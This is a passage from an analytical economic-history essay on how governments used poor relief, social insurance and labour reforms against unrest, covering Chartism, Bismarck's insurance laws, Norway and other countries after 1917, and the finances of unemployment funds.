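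Many of these campaigners joined Chartism, the mass movement named after the People's Charter of 1838, which demanded the vote for all men and five other parliamentary reforms. Their reasoning was close to Acemoglu and Robinson's. They argued that a Parliament elected by ratepayers had taken away a protection more than two centuries old, so only a Parliament elected by workers could be trusted to restore it. The Chartist petition of 1842, with more than three million signatures, listed the new Poor Law among its complaints. The Commons voted 287 to 49 against hearing the petitioners.

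The Poor Law was one of several causes of Chartism. Workers also resented being left out when the vote was extended in 1832, and the movement grew when trade was bad and shrank when it recovered. Chartism would probably have existed without the 1834 Act, but the campaign against the Poor Law gave it speakers, local committees and a grievance that families felt directly.

The government did not give working men the vote until 1867, but it relaxed its rules on poor relief much sooner. From 1842 the commissioners let many northern districts support unemployed men at home if they did a set task, such as breaking stones. Ministers could make this concession without changing the law and withdraw it just as easily. Meanwhile, they used troops and prison against Chartists who took up arms.

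### What relief, other work and force each did

The years after 1834 provide a rough test of how much poor relief had helped to keep order. Parishes that had spent generously cut relief by about a third, which should have brought worse unrest if relief had been the main thing preserving order. Arson continued, but the rural south never saw another rising on the scale of Swing. Good harvests, the transportation of rioters to Australia and the loss of so many threshing machines could all help explain why.

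Relief probably did most to keep order in the eighteenth century, when the danger was a few months of expensive bread and a payment could cover the extra expense. It was less suited to displacement, because labourers who had permanently lost their winter work wanted wages and often resented having to ask the parish for help. The prospect of other work seems to have done more to keep displaced labourers from rioting, though the evidence is only correlational. That prospect depended on hiring in nearby towns, which magistrates had not arranged.

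Force helped end the rising but had not prevented it. England's rulers could withstand the rising because the rioters were scattered and poorly armed, and wanted higher wages more than a new government.

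## German social insurance and the socialist vote

In the 1870s the German government faced opponents who, unlike the Swing rioters, had a party and a plan for governing the country. The Socialist Workers' Party, formed in 1875, demanded a ten-hour day and an end to Sunday work, but also the defeat of capitalism and the abolition of private property. Socialists won 3.2 percent of the vote in 1871 and 9.1 percent in 1877.

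Chancellor Otto von Bismarck banned socialist organisations in 1878 and then introduced compulsory insurance for sickness (1883), accidents (1884) and old age (1889). The socialists gained votes after the insurance laws, and gained most where the laws changed most. People often cite Bismarck's combination of policies as proof that a government can tame a revolutionary movement with social insurance, but these gains show that the claim is partly wrong.

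### The ban

In May and June 1878 two men tried to kill Kaiser Wilhelm I. Bismarck blamed the socialists, though he knew they were not responsible, according to the introduction to *Anti-Socialist Law (October 21, 1878)*, a translation published by German History in Documents and Images. He called an election, and the new, more conservative Reichstag (the national parliament) passed the law that October.

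The law required the police to ban any society, meeting or publication that used socialist agitation to try to overthrow the political or social order. Members of a banned society could be fined up to 500 marks or jailed for up to three months, and its leaders could be jailed for up to a year. The government could also expel people from districts where it thought public safety was in danger. In *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, Kersting (2025) reports that the authorities banned more than 200 associations and 400 publications within a year. A third of the associations were social clubs, some of them choirs. By the time the law lapsed in 1890, the courts had sentenced about 1,500 people to a total of more than 800 years in prison.

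The law had two gaps that became important later. Socialists could still stand for the Reichstag as individuals and hold meetings during election campaigns. The authorities also could not close workers' independent mutual-aid funds without first trying to supervise them.

### What Bismarck wanted from insurance

In November 1881 Bismarck read the Reichstag a message from the emperor, translated as *Kaiser Wilhelm I's Royal Proclamation on Social Policy*. It announced bills on accidents and sickness, and argued that the state had to promote workers' welfare as well as repress the socialists.

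In a speech of March 1884, published as *Bismarck's Reichstag Speech on the Law for Workers' Compensation*, Bismarck called insurance the complement to the ban on socialist organizations, because he thought it unjust to stop a large class of citizens from defending itself and then offer it no help. He wanted to "strengthen the domestic peace" and hoped the government could eventually do without the ban. He also said that France had no poor law and had been unsettled for decades.

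At other times Bismarck was blunter. In 1881 he said he aimed to create "a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". In November 1884 he told the Reichstag that even the modest social reforms so far would not exist if there were no socialists and nobody feared them. This comes close to stating Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that rulers make concessions out of fear, although Bismarck had a reason to play up the danger, since the Reichstag had twice failed to pass his accident bill.

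### The rules

| Law | Who paid | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sickness, 1883 | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third | Doctor, medicine and up to 13 weeks of sick pay |
| Accidents, 1884 | Employers | Support after serious accidents at work |
| Old age and disability, 1889 | Workers and employers equally, plus a state subsidy | A pension at 70 after 30 years of contributions, or on becoming disabled after 5 |

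The sickness law took effect on 1 December 1884. It covered blue-collar workers in industry and some lower-paid staff, but not farm workers, domestic servants or the self-employed. Sick pay had to be at least half the usual daily wage of an ordinary labourer in the area, so a skilled man who earned twice that wage could receive a quarter of his normal pay. According to *Gesetz über die Krankenversicherung vom 22. Mai 1883*, a page on a German website about trade-union history, workers elected two-thirds of each fund's board and employers one-third.

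Contributions averaged about 1.5 percent of wages. On a wage of 1,000 marks a year, the worker would have paid 10 marks and the employer 5. The law also saved money on poor relief, because workers and employers now paid for help that public funds had covered. It was therefore a cheap concession to the poor. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model the rich hand over part of their income, but German workers paid for most of their own sickness insurance. Kersting notes that it is unclear whether the scheme redistributed anything.

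The socialists voted against the law because they wanted a more generous one. They demanded cover for all workers, including foreigners, and sick pay equal to the full local wage for as long as someone was unable to work. They also wanted to abolish the funds that employers ran in their own factories.

None of the three laws helped a healthy worker who lost a job to a machine. Bismarck's insurance covered risks that industrial work had made more common, such as injury, but unemployed workers still had to turn to poor relief. The insurance is therefore a much clearer example of a state responding to industrialisation than of one responding to displacement.

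### What workers gained

Even a cheap scheme could be worth a lot to its members. *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2019) estimates that before 1884 a single visit to a doctor could cost an uninsured worker 60 to 70 percent of a week's wage. The paper compares death rates among blue-collar workers and their families with those among public servants, who also tended to live in towns but whose access to health care did not change. The data cover 36 Prussian districts from 1877 to 1900.

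Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends until the insurance began, and then the blue-collar rate fell faster. Bauernschuster and colleagues estimate that insurance cut blue-collar mortality by 6.2 to 11.4 percent by the turn of the century, which would account for 24 to 45 percent of the decline over the period.

This comparison has weaknesses. Healthier people may have moved into industrial jobs, and the size of each occupation is known only from censuses in 1882, 1895 and 1907, with estimates in between. A second comparison, of whole counties according to how many blue-collar workers each had before the reform, avoids the problem of people changing jobs. By this method, insurance prevented 0.83 deaths a year per 1,000 people in the average county, about a sixth of the total decline up to 1904. That is plausible, given that about 15 percent of the population was eligible and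 roughly another 25 percent lived with someone who was.

Much of the fall in mortality came from fewer deaths from infectious diseases, especially tuberculosis, even though doctors could not yet cure most infections. Mortality fell more where funds spent more on doctors and treatment, but spending on sick pay had no such relationship. Bauernschuster and colleagues suggest that doctors taught working-class families about hygiene and how diseases spread. To get sick pay, insured workers had to see a doctor after three days off work, which brought doctors into contact with people who had rarely met one.

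### The socialist vote

Political scientists disagree about what happens when a government adopts a rival party's main policy. Bonnie Meguid argues that the government can take over the issue because it has more experience of legislating and better access to voters. Others think voters will keep trusting the party that has always campaigned on it. Kersting tested these ideas on Bismarck's sickness insurance.

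The test relies on some workers having had health insurance before the law. Miners had belonged to compulsory guild funds for generations, and many large firms ran their own funds. Kersting estimates from an 1876 Prussian survey of firms and other official records that about 35 percent of blue-collar workers were already insured. Coverage ranged from 18 percent of workers in building and wood to 61 percent in textiles and 100 percent in mining. The law therefore expanded coverage much more in a town of builders than in a town of miners.

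For each of 229 Prussian constituencies, Kersting calculated the newly insured workers as a share of the population, which averaged 5 percent. He then used a difference-in-differences design to compare how the socialist vote changed in more and less exposed constituencies across seven elections from 1874 to 1890. The main risk is that places with many newly insured workers also had many blue-collar workers, who might have been turning to the socialists anyway. Kersting therefore allowed the effect of the blue-collar share to differ at each election, and did the same for religion and for whether the police had banned a local organisation.

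Up to 1881, exposure to the law made no clear difference to changes in the socialist vote. From 1884, the vote rose faster where more workers were newly insured. The table shows the average rise since 1881, when the socialist vote averaged 2.8 percent, and the additional rise in a constituency where the newly insured share of the population was one standard deviation higher. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread around the average, was 2.15 percentage points.

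| Election | Average socialist vote | Average rise since 1881 | Additional rise with one standard deviation more newly insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | 4.8 percent | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 1887 | 5.8 percent | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 1890 | 12.5 percent | 9.7 points | 3.1 points |

Kersting emphasises that the additional rise of 1.6 points in 1884 was about 80 percent of the average rise. By 1890 the additional rise was larger in points but only about a third of the average, because the socialists were gaining rapidly almost everywhere.

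Kersting's result shows that the socialists did better where the law brought more people into insurance, which is the opposite of what Bismarck wanted. It doesn't show that the law caused 80 percent of their gains, because his method can detect only differences between constituencies. If the insurance laws had lowered the socialist vote by two points in every constituency, the method would not have detected it. Kersting acknowledges that he can't say how the socialists would have done without the reform.

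The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Kersting measured earlier insurance coverage differently, the estimate for 1884 fell by more than half but remained clearly positive. The conservatives and national liberals, who supported Bismarck, lost votes in the more exposed constituencies, though that estimate is less precise. Turnout did not change, and there is only weak evidence that the socialists won more seats.

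### Why insurance helped the socialists

The government announced the sickness bill after the 1881 election, and the scheme began shortly after the 1884 election. The socialists were therefore already gaining votes before the scheme had paid for any newly insured worker to see a doctor, so that care cannot explain their early gains. Kersting also found no sign that more exposed constituencies attracted more migrants or created more industrial jobs.

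Kersting's explanation is that voters credited the socialists with the reform. In 1884 the party asked everyone who wanted real social reform to vote socialist, and it often quoted in its campaigns Bismarck's admission that there would have been no reform without the socialists. In 1886 the head of the police wrote in an internal report that workers found the party's claim to have brought about the reform credible. This is useful evidence because the police had no obvious reason to flatter the socialists.

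Resentment is another possible explanation. In the autumn of 1884, newly insured workers knew that their employers would soon deduct contributions from their wages, but they had not yet received any benefits. Bauernschuster and colleagues report that workers were unenthusiastic at first. Some may have voted socialist because the party had opposed the law. Resentment should have faded as people began to use the insurance, but the estimated effect was larger in 1890 and still present in 1912. Both motives may have mattered in 1884, but Kersting's explanation fits the later elections better.

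### Did the socialists become less revolutionary?

If Bismarck's social insurance was meant to prevent a revolt, it could have succeeded even while the socialist party grew, as long as the party gave up on revolution. Kersting argues, using several kinds of evidence, that the party did become more reformist.

Soon after the reform, 19 of the party's 24 Reichstag members wanted to support a government subsidy for steamship lines because it would create work in the shipyards. The subsidy also served the government's colonial policy, which the party opposed, and the dispute nearly split the party. Wilhelm Liebknecht, a leading socialist who had fiercely criticised parliament, also began to favour practical reforms.

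The party put a lot of effort into the insurance system. The law let workers join independent mutual funds instead of the new local ones, and the socialists held more than 1,000 events to recruit members. About 800,000 workers joined such funds in 1885, almost a fifth of everyone insured. Kersting finds this astonishing, because employers did not contribute to mutual funds and members had to pay more.

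Employers' interests make this less astonishing. As Bauernschuster and colleagues point out, employers preferred to hire workers who belonged to mutual funds because the employer then paid nothing. Some of those 800,000 workers may have joined to get or keep a job. The funds' appeal did not last, and by 1893 their share of insured workers had fallen below 10 percent.

Kersting also checked whether the radical wing explained the party's gains. The radicals' main newspaper, *Der Sozialdemokrat*, was illegal, but its subscription lists for 1887 to 1890 survive. The effect of insurance on the socialist vote was no larger in constituencies where the paper had readers, and if anything it was smaller. This suggests that revolutionary agitation was not behind the gains, but it does not show that insurance made the party more moderate.

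Repression could have pushed the party in the same direction. The ban barred the party from almost all activity except elections, so its Reichstag members, who were mostly moderates, became its main public voices. Thomson, in *Authoritarian Repression and Electoral Opposition*, found that when the police expelled local leaders, ideological leadership moved to the party's Reichstag members. On this account, the ban unintentionally made the party more parliamentary, and it might have done so without any insurance.

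The party did not moderate its official language. In 1891, a year after the ban ended, it adopted a new programme at Erfurt that began with a Marxist account of capitalism's inevitable decline and ended with a list of practical demands. But many historians would agree that the Social Democrats, as the party now called itself, behaved more and more like a party of reform, though nobody has measured how much of this was due to insurance.

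*Gesetz über die Invaliditäts- und Altersversicherung vom 22. Juni 1889*, another page on the same trade-union history site, gives a plausible reason why insurance could have mattered in the long run. Tens of thousands of workers helped run the system alongside people from other classes, and according to the page this undoubtedly eased class tensions and strengthened reformism. "Undoubtedly" is too strong, because the workers who chose to sit on insurance boards were probably more reformist to begin with.

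### Separating insurance from repression and growth

Researchers also disagree about what the ban did. Kersting found no fall in the socialist vote in the 30 constituencies where the authorities had banned an organisation. Between 1878 and 1890, the vote there rose about 3.8 points more than elsewhere. An earlier version of the study, *Welfare Reform and Repression in an Autocracy*, reached the same conclusion about both the ban and insurance. Thomson, by contrast, found that expelling socialists reduced their vote, but that the effect shrank with each expulsion and after the first election that followed.

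The two findings are compatible. Banning a choir or a trade union may have angered its members without stopping them from voting, while expelling an organiser removed someone the local party needed for its next campaign. The party eventually learned to manage without the expelled organisers.

This matters for judging the effect of insurance because repression eased just as insurance arrived. Red Saxony's *Expulsions under the Lesser State of Siege*, a table on a website about the period, lists 217 expulsions in 1881, 35 in 1884 and 17 in 1885. If expulsions held down the socialist vote, their decline explains some of its recovery in 1884. Kersting's comparison accounts for whether a constituency had a banned organisation, but not for how severe police repression was each year. The decline in expulsions would bias his result only if it was larger in constituencies with many newly insured workers.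 That is possible, because the police expelled people mainly from Berlin, Hamburg and Leipzig. Of these cities, only Berlin was in Prussia, though Hamburg's neighbour Altona was too.

Economic growth is harder to allow for, because no one has separated its effect on unrest from that of insurance. Germany had one of the fastest-growing economies in Europe between 1870 and 1913, and Horn and Kevins report that industrial labourers rose from 20 to 25 percent of the workforce within a decade of 1871. This gave the socialists more potential voters, but it also gave people who lost work in one trade a better chance of finding it in another. As in England, that prospect may have done more than the state's help to calm displaced workers. But a financial crash in 1873 began a long period of instability, so prosperity can't explain all of the calm.

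### Did insurance stabilise Germany?

If stability means that the programme lasted, the insurance succeeded, since Germany's present health system grew out of it.

If absorbing economic disruption means that the government or regime survived, Bismarck's government did not, but the monarchy did until 1918, when it fell at the end of a lost war. Bismarck had to resign in 1890, after an election in which the socialists won more votes than any other party. He had already told a Bavarian diplomat that his reform had not tied the workers to the state. The historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler argues that insurance integrated workers into the nation, and cites the Social Democrats' support for the war in 1914 as a sign of this. But that was thirty years after the sickness law, and socialist parties in several other countries also supported the war, including in France, which had done much less to insure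 its workers. Insurance may have helped the monarchy, but the Social Democrats' support for the war is weak evidence that it did.

The third meaning, less disorder, is the hardest to test. The ban covered trade unions too, so a year with little unrest in the 1880s is weak evidence that workers were content. *Why the Early German Socialists Opposed the World's First Modern Welfare State*, a magazine essay reposted by Circolo Rosselli Milano, cites the clearest counterexample to the idea that the laws pacified workers, the miners' strike of 1889. Miners had had compulsory health insurance for longer than any other group, but they went on strike for higher pay and shorter shifts, which sick pay did not provide.

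## Social policy across countries after the Russian Revolution

The Bolshevik Revolution of November 1917 alarmed governments in many countries at once, which allows a broader comparison than Bismarck's Germany alone. In 1919 the Bolsheviks founded the Communist International, or Comintern, to spread revolution abroad. Rasmussen and Knutsen use these events to test the prediction of Acemoglu and Robinson's model that rulers make concessions when they fear revolution. They searched Norwegian archives for evidence of what politicians and employers were thinking, and compared labour laws and benefits in up to 169 countries.

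### How Norway got the eight-hour day

Norway had given men the vote in 1898 and women in 1913, except for people on poor relief. In the model, this should have been enough to bring social reform, because the poor are the majority. But in 1915 parliament rejected an eight-hour working day by 70 votes to 20, and instead passed a ten-hour limit that left out major industries and would not apply until 1920. This was partly because elections had two rounds, so Liberals and Conservatives could unite against Labour in the second. In 1918 Labour won 18 seats, when in proportion to its vote it would have won 41.

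That year radicals led by Martin Tranmæl took over the Labour Party, which reserved the right to use "revolutionary mass-action". Their supporters were forming workers' and soldiers' councils on the Russian model, and in 1919 the party joined Comintern. Historians disagree about how serious the radicals were about revolution. Some leaders planned a takeover in November 1918 but dropped the idea, and the movement had few weapons.

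The Norwegian government's private preparations show that its fear was real. The Liberal prime minister, Gunnar Knudsen, set up a secret security commission. The army prepared special units of about 8,500 men, with 4,500 more in support, and excluded men from the lower classes because they might side with strikers. In 1920 Knudsen's Conservative successor, Otto Halvorsen, told his party's members of parliament who should govern if revolutionaries removed the cabinet.

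After the German revolution of November 1918, Knudsen told the employers' association that an eight-hour law was coming. In January 1919 its chief executive told the board that the association would once have fought the demand with every means it had, but that resistance now might lead workers to seize power. Employers, he said, had to "save that which can be saved". Parliament passed the law by acclamation that summer, though 31 of its members had voted against an eight-hour day in 1918.

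The board's minutes are better evidence than speeches in parliament, because the board kept them secret and meant to destroy them. Still, an executive who wants a reluctant board to make concessions has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Rasmussen and Knutsen also acknowledge other influences, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Its signatories had committed themselves to the eight-hour day, which made it harder for Norwegian employers to argue that it would ruin them against foreign competitors.

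The law forbade employers to cut daily wages, so hourly pay had to rise. The eight-hour day could cost employers less elsewhere. Gunnesmo and Hansen, in *Labor-Market Effects of Introducing the 8-Hour Workday*, found that when Denmark adopted it in 1919, hourly wages rose to compensate only in Copenhagen. Workers in the provinces probably gave up some daily pay in exchange for shorter hours.

Parliament also adopted proportional representation in November 1919. Knudsen had opposed electoral reform before the war, but now argued that the unfair system had helped revolutionaries take over the Labour Party. The leading Conservative Fredrik Stang wrote that the alternative was revolution and civil war. After the 1921 election, Tranmæl admitted that workers had become more interested in parliament. Labour left Comintern in 1923, and Jacobin's *To Moscow and Back* (2019) notes that the party has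 been the largest after every election since 1927. The concessions probably helped the moderates, but Comintern also drove the party away by demanding that it end its joint membership with the unions.

### What happened to the promises

Norway provides a direct test of the commitment problem, because the same politicians enacted some concessions and only promised others.

| Concession | How far it had got | What happened when the threat faded |
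|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour day | Law in 1919 | Survived |
| Proportional representation | Constitutional change in 1919 | Survived |
| Higher pay and 14 days' paid holiday | Arbitration awards | New agreements in 1922 cut pay, and holidays to 8 days |
| Public ownership of industry | Commission set up in 1919 | Parliament cut its funding and remit in 1923 |
| Old-age pensions | Parliament chose a scheme in 1923 | No pensions until 1936 |

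Workers would have been right to distrust the promises. The Conservatives voted every year until 1922 to continue the commission on public ownership, then turned against it in 1923. If they had come to believe in the reforms for their own sake, they would have had less reason to drop them as soon as the danger passed.

The test has a weakness, because politicians may have put off the reforms they liked least or the most expensive ones. Public ownership threatened employers far more than shorter hours did, and opponents of the pension complained about the burden on public budgets. These proposals might have failed even if the threat of revolution had lasted.

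The holidays suggest that reforms are more likely to last when they are written into law than when they depend on wage agreements. Workers were already taking 14 days off when they lost six of them. Wage agreements expire, so employers only had to wait for the next round of bargaining to cut the holidays. By contrast, ending the eight-hour day would have required a majority in parliament to vote openly against it.

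### Measuring fear in other countries

No archive work on this scale exists for dozens of countries, so Rasmussen and Knutsen measure revolutionary threat more simply, by whether groups in a country were invited to the congress that founded Comintern. Leon Trotsky issued the invitations in January 1919. The Bolsheviks chose radical organisations and avoided reformist ones, so an invitation reflects their judgement of where revolutionaries were strong. The invitations also warned local elites, and Comintern membership could bring money and help with organising. Rasmussen and Knutsen use invitations rather than attendance because parties chose whether to attend.

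The second measure is whether workers or soldiers formed at least one council in 1918 or 1919. Councils claimed powers that belonged to parliaments and employers, and soldiers' councils were a sign that the army might not obey orders.

Both measures are crude. Hungary, where communists took power in March 1919, gets the same score as Denmark. The list of invitations in Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Online Appendices for Reforming to Survive* covers 27 countries besides Russia. All but the United States, Australia and Japan are European, and few European countries are missing. The comparison is therefore largely between Europe and the rest of the world, so any difference could also reflect other events in Europe between 1914 and 1919.

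Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, measure the threat of revolution by revolutions in neighbouring countries. They found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions nearby. The advantage of this measure is that a government's own policies are unlikely to have caused a revolution next door. But a slump or a war can cause both a revolution in one country and reform in its neighbour, and Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to wider voting rights.

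Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, found in worldwide data that threats of revolution explain why governments gave the vote to poorer classes, but not why they gave it to women. Parties seem to have supported votes for women mainly to win elections. This makes the finding about class more convincing, since a general trend towards democracy would have affected both.

### Hours and benefits

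Rasmussen and Knutsen's main outcome is the number of hours a man in industry could legally work each week before overtime rules applied. They compare invited countries with others, allowing for income and population. All estimates except the first also allow for permanent differences between countries and for changes common to all countries in a given year.

| Comparison | Weekly hours in invited countries |
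|---|---|
| 1919 only | 11.4 lower |
| Up to 1925 | 10.8 lower |
| Up to 1925, allowing for the share of people in the armed forces | 10.0 lower |
| Up to 1925, allowing for average hours in the region | 6.6 lower |
| Up to 1988, allowing for each country's own trend | 7.5 lower |

The estimate also stays between about 9 and 13 hours after allowing for inflation, union membership, social democratic parties or the level of democracy. Tests that moved the invitations to 1889, 1899, 1909 or any year from 1914 to 1918 found no clear effect, so the invited countries weren't simply continuing an earlier trend. The smaller figure for regional hours suggests that governments also copied their neighbours.

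The size of these effects depends on Rasmussen and Knutsen's assumption that countries without a law had a 72-hour limit, so a first law setting a 48-hour week counts as a cut of 24 hours. Most people gained much less. Two-thirds of Norwegian union members worked 54 hours or more in November 1918, and for someone working 54 hours, a 48-hour week was a cut of six. Britain counts as having a 72-hour week throughout because unions there won shorter hours by bargaining rather than through a law.

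A safer measure is whether a country passed a law in 1919 that reduced hours. Invited countries were about 41 percentage points more likely to pass one. Multiplying this by 24 hours gives roughly 10 hours, so the estimates in the table could mostly reflect how many countries passed a first law.

To measure benefits, Rasmussen and Knutsen counted the redistributive programmes that covered industrial workers for old age, sickness, maternity, accidents, unemployment and the cost of children. Invited countries had about 1.5 to 2.4 more programmes than others by 1925, and no country had more than five.

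This result is weaker than the one on hours, because it relies on data going back to 1789 and some invited countries, such as Germany, had introduced insurance decades before 1919. When Rasmussen and Knutsen start in 1914 and allow for each country's own trend, the effect on old-age programmes falls by about two-thirds. The effects on old age, sickness and maternity are no longer statistically clear, but those on unemployment and accidents still are. This makes sense for unemployment insurance, which was still rare in 1914 and so had the most room to grow.

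### The First World War as a rival explanation

In Rasmussen and Knutsen's list, neutral countries generally limited the working week sooner than countries that had fought in the war, which is the opposite of what we would expect if governments were rewarding workers for wartime sacrifices. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland all had laws setting a week of 48 hours or less by the end of 1919. Among the countries that fought, Austria, Bulgaria, France and Germany also had such laws by then, but Belgium waited until 1922 and Italy until 1923. Britain, the United States and Japan still had none by 1925.

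The war affected neutral countries too. Hydro's *1919 the 8 hour day*, a company history, describes industrial workers in the Norwegian town of Notodden whose money ran out before the end of the week, however simply they ate. They set up councils on the Russian model, and calls for an eight-hour day grew because people were exhausted. Hardship like this could have made workers more radical and also made reform seem fairer to politicians who weren't afraid of them. Measuring the war's effect by the number of soldiers does not account for this.

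The war also helped cause the Russian Revolution, and the peace conference that followed the war created the ILO, which made the 48-hour week a main goal. The effect of the invitations hardly changes when Rasmussen and Knutsen control for ILO membership. But the ILO's founders wanted to reduce unrest, so fear of revolution may have worked partly through the ILO, and the data can't separate the two influences.

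The war is probably a large part of why so many countries introduced reforms at the same time. It is a weaker explanation for why Norwegian employers suddenly accepted a reform they had always opposed. Their board minutes suggest they did so out of fear.

### From the 1920s to the Cold War

The average gap in legal working hours between invited countries and others was 12 hours in 1923 and still three to five hours in 1989. Rasmussen and Knutsen think communist parties sustained the threat of revolution. Countries that had sent delegates to the first Comintern congress were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to have a communist party. Controlling for these parties reduces one estimate of the long-run effect on hours from 4.6 to 2.6, which is no longer statistically significant. But communist parties may have done well where workers were already strong enough to win shorter hours.

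Working-time laws could also have lasted without any continuing threat. Rasmussen (2023), in *The great standardisation*, found that countries rarely reform working hours, but that reforms are large and tend to reduce hours. A country that adopted the 48-hour week in 1919 could keep its lead for decades without further reform.

During the Cold War, the rival system abroad may have mattered more than the risk of an uprising at home. Herbert Obinger and Carina Schmitt argued in 2011 that competition between East and West encouraged governments in both blocs to expand welfare, because each wanted to keep its citizens loyal. This would help explain generous benefits in countries where few people expected a revolution. The argument is hard to test because much of the West also had fast growth and strong unions in these years. Rivalry may have helped build Western welfare states, but it can't have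 been the only thing sustaining them, since they survived the collapse of communism.

### Where the threat led to repression or dictatorship

Communists governed Hungary for only a few months in 1919. The counter-revolutionary regime that followed did little for workers, and Rasmussen and Knutsen describe a "general lack of reform" there. Under the threat model, the new rulers had little reason to concede because they had already defeated the revolutionaries. A simple version of the theory would have predicted large concessions, since Hungary had perhaps the most serious revolutionary threat of any country on Rasmussen and Knutsen's list.

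Italy is harder to classify. Workers occupied factories in 1920, and the government proposed giving them a share in management. Benito Mussolini took office in October 1922, and Italy adopted the 48-hour week in 1923. In data on working hours, the change looks like a concession to a threatening labour movement, but those data leave out the repression of that movement. Mussolini's supporters had been attacking unions and socialist offices for years, and his government went on to ban independent unions and opposition parties.

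Reform did not guarantee that democracy would survive. Germany introduced the eight-hour day and works councils after its revolution but was a dictatorship by 1933. Rasmussen and Knutsen test whether the threat of revolution led to reform, not whether reform prevented revolution. Outside Russia, communists failed to hold power anywhere in Europe in these years, whether or not a country made concessions, so comparing countries can't show how much the concessions helped.

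It is also unclear why some governments relied on concessions and others on force. Rasmussen and Knutsen expected autocratic governments to repress more, but their early tests did not clearly support this. They suggest that repression is easier where unions and socialist parties are too weak to organise a response. They also think federal states such as the United States may find it harder to create national programmes. Neither idea has been properly tested yet.

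## Which designs lasted: the records of individual programmes

Norway kept the eight-hour day, which was already law, and postponed the pensions its politicians had only promised. But some laws last much longer than others. Germany's sickness insurance has run since 1884, while unemployment insurance ran into so much trouble in Germany and Britain that it brought down a government in each country.

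| Programme | Who pays | Who qualifies | Coverage | Who runs it | How it adjusts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German sickness and pension insurance, from 1883 | Workers and employers, with a state subsidy for pensions | Contributors | Industrial workers, later most employees | Funds with elected boards | Contribution rates; pensions follow wages since 1957 | Still running |
| British unemployment insurance, from 1911 | Workers, employers and the state | Contributors, and from 1921 many others | 2.25 million, then about 12 million | Government labour exchanges | Acts of Parliament; a standing committee from 1934 | Crisis in 1931, rebuilt in 1934, replaced in 1996 |
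| German unemployment insurance, from 1927 | Workers and employers, with state loans | People with 26 weeks' recent work | About 17 million | A self-governing national agency | At first, new laws | Crisis in 1930, still running in altered form |
| US Social Security, from 1935 | Workers and employers | Contributors and their families | About half of workers, now nearly all | A federal agency | Acts of Congress; benefits follow prices since 1975 | Still running |
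| US Trade Adjustment Assistance, from 1962 | General taxpayers | Groups of workers who lost jobs to imports | Seldom more than a few hundred thousand people | Federal and state labour departments | Congress renews it every few years | Closed to new groups in 2022 |

### The arithmetic of an unemployment fund

Suppose 1,000 insured workers each earn 100 a week and the fund pays anyone out of work half the usual wage. If 50 of them lose their jobs, the fund pays 2,500 a week, and the 950 people still working earn 95,000. Contributions of about 2.6 percent of pay therefore balance the fund.

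The balancing rate is b × u / (1 − u), where b is the replacement rate (the benefit as a share of the wage it replaces) and u is the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment rate | Balancing rate when benefit is half the wage |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 15 percent | 8.8 percent |
| 30 percent | 21.4 percent |

Rising unemployment adds claimants to an unemployment insurance fund and removes contributors. If unemployment rises sixfold, from 5 to 30 percent, the contribution rate needed to balance the fund rises eightfold. This is partly why *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (AI Frontiers, 2025) proposes charging firms for their use of AI.

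A fund can avoid such rates by saving in good years or borrowing in bad ones, but only if the bad years end. Otherwise someone has to cut benefits or stop paying some of the unemployed. In the fund's accounts, u is the share of members who draw benefit, so a government can balance them by moving people off benefit even if none of them finds work.

### The German fund, 1927 to 1930

Germany's unemployment insurance law of July 1927 passed by an overwhelming majority, even though no party that traditionally represented the unions was in government, according to *Reichstag Debate on the Unemployment Insurance Act* (German History in Documents and Images). The law gave unemployed people a legal right to benefit. Workers and employers split a contribution of 3 percent of wages equally. A 1930 written answer in the British Parliament (Hansard) put the number insured at about 17 million. Benefit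 ranged from 75 percent of a standard wage for the lowest paid to 35 percent for the highest, plus 5 percent for each dependant.

German unemployment benefit lasted 26 weeks. After that, people in need could get emergency benefit, funded by national and local taxes, and then relief from their town. Barber's *Unemployment Insurance in Germany* (1934), a staff report for the committee that planned US Social Security, explains that 10,000 local sickness insurance offices collected the contributions because they already existed and knew local conditions.

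The finances left little room for error. According to *„Arbeitsmarktpolitik“ in der Depression* (Adamy and Steffen, 1982), the designers expected to collect 52.5 million Reichsmarks (RM) a month in contributions and spend 75 RM a month on each claimant, which would cover 700,000 people. A full reserve would have covered another 600,000 for three months. In the winter of 1928–29, 3.27 million people were out of work. The following summer, a Labour Ministry official still told a committee of experts that the crisis was exceptional and need not be expected again.

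An average of 1.275 million people drew benefits in 1929, but contributions covered only 827,000 of them. Covering everyone would have required raising the contribution from 3 percent to about 4.6 percent (3 × 1.275 / 0.827). Since 7.5 percent of members were drawing benefits, the formula implies a replacement rate of about 0.57. The table uses that rate to estimate what other caseloads would have cost.

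| People drawing benefit | Share of 17 million members | Balancing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000, the most the fund could support | 4.7 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 1.275 million, the average for 1929 | 7.5 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 1.84 million, the figure for 1930 | 10.8 percent | 6.9 percent |
| 3.14 million, if everyone registered as unemployed in 1930 had qualified | 18.5 percent | 12.9 percent |
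| 6.13 million, if everyone registered in February 1932 had qualified | 36 percent | 32 percent |

The average of 3.14 million for 1930 comes from Hansard (1931). The lower rows are rough because they assume that membership and the replacement rate stayed the same. In March 1930 the governing parties were fighting over whether contributions should be 3.5 or 4 percent. By these estimates, neither rate would have paid for the claimants of 1929, let alone those of 1930. By the end of May, 2.63 million people were unemployed (Hansard, 1930), though unemployment usually fell in spring.

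The quarrel was hard to avoid because the law required the national government to lend the fund the difference whenever contributions fell short, so every shortfall affected the budget. The fund's deficit had reached 426 million RM by March 1930. Chancellor Hermann Müller's coalition stretched from his own Social Democrats to the industry-aligned German People's Party. The Social Democrats wanted contributions of 4 percent and no limit on state support. The People's Party wanted to keep contributions at 3.5 percent, fix the state's subsidy and make savings inside the fund, which in practice meant lower benefits.

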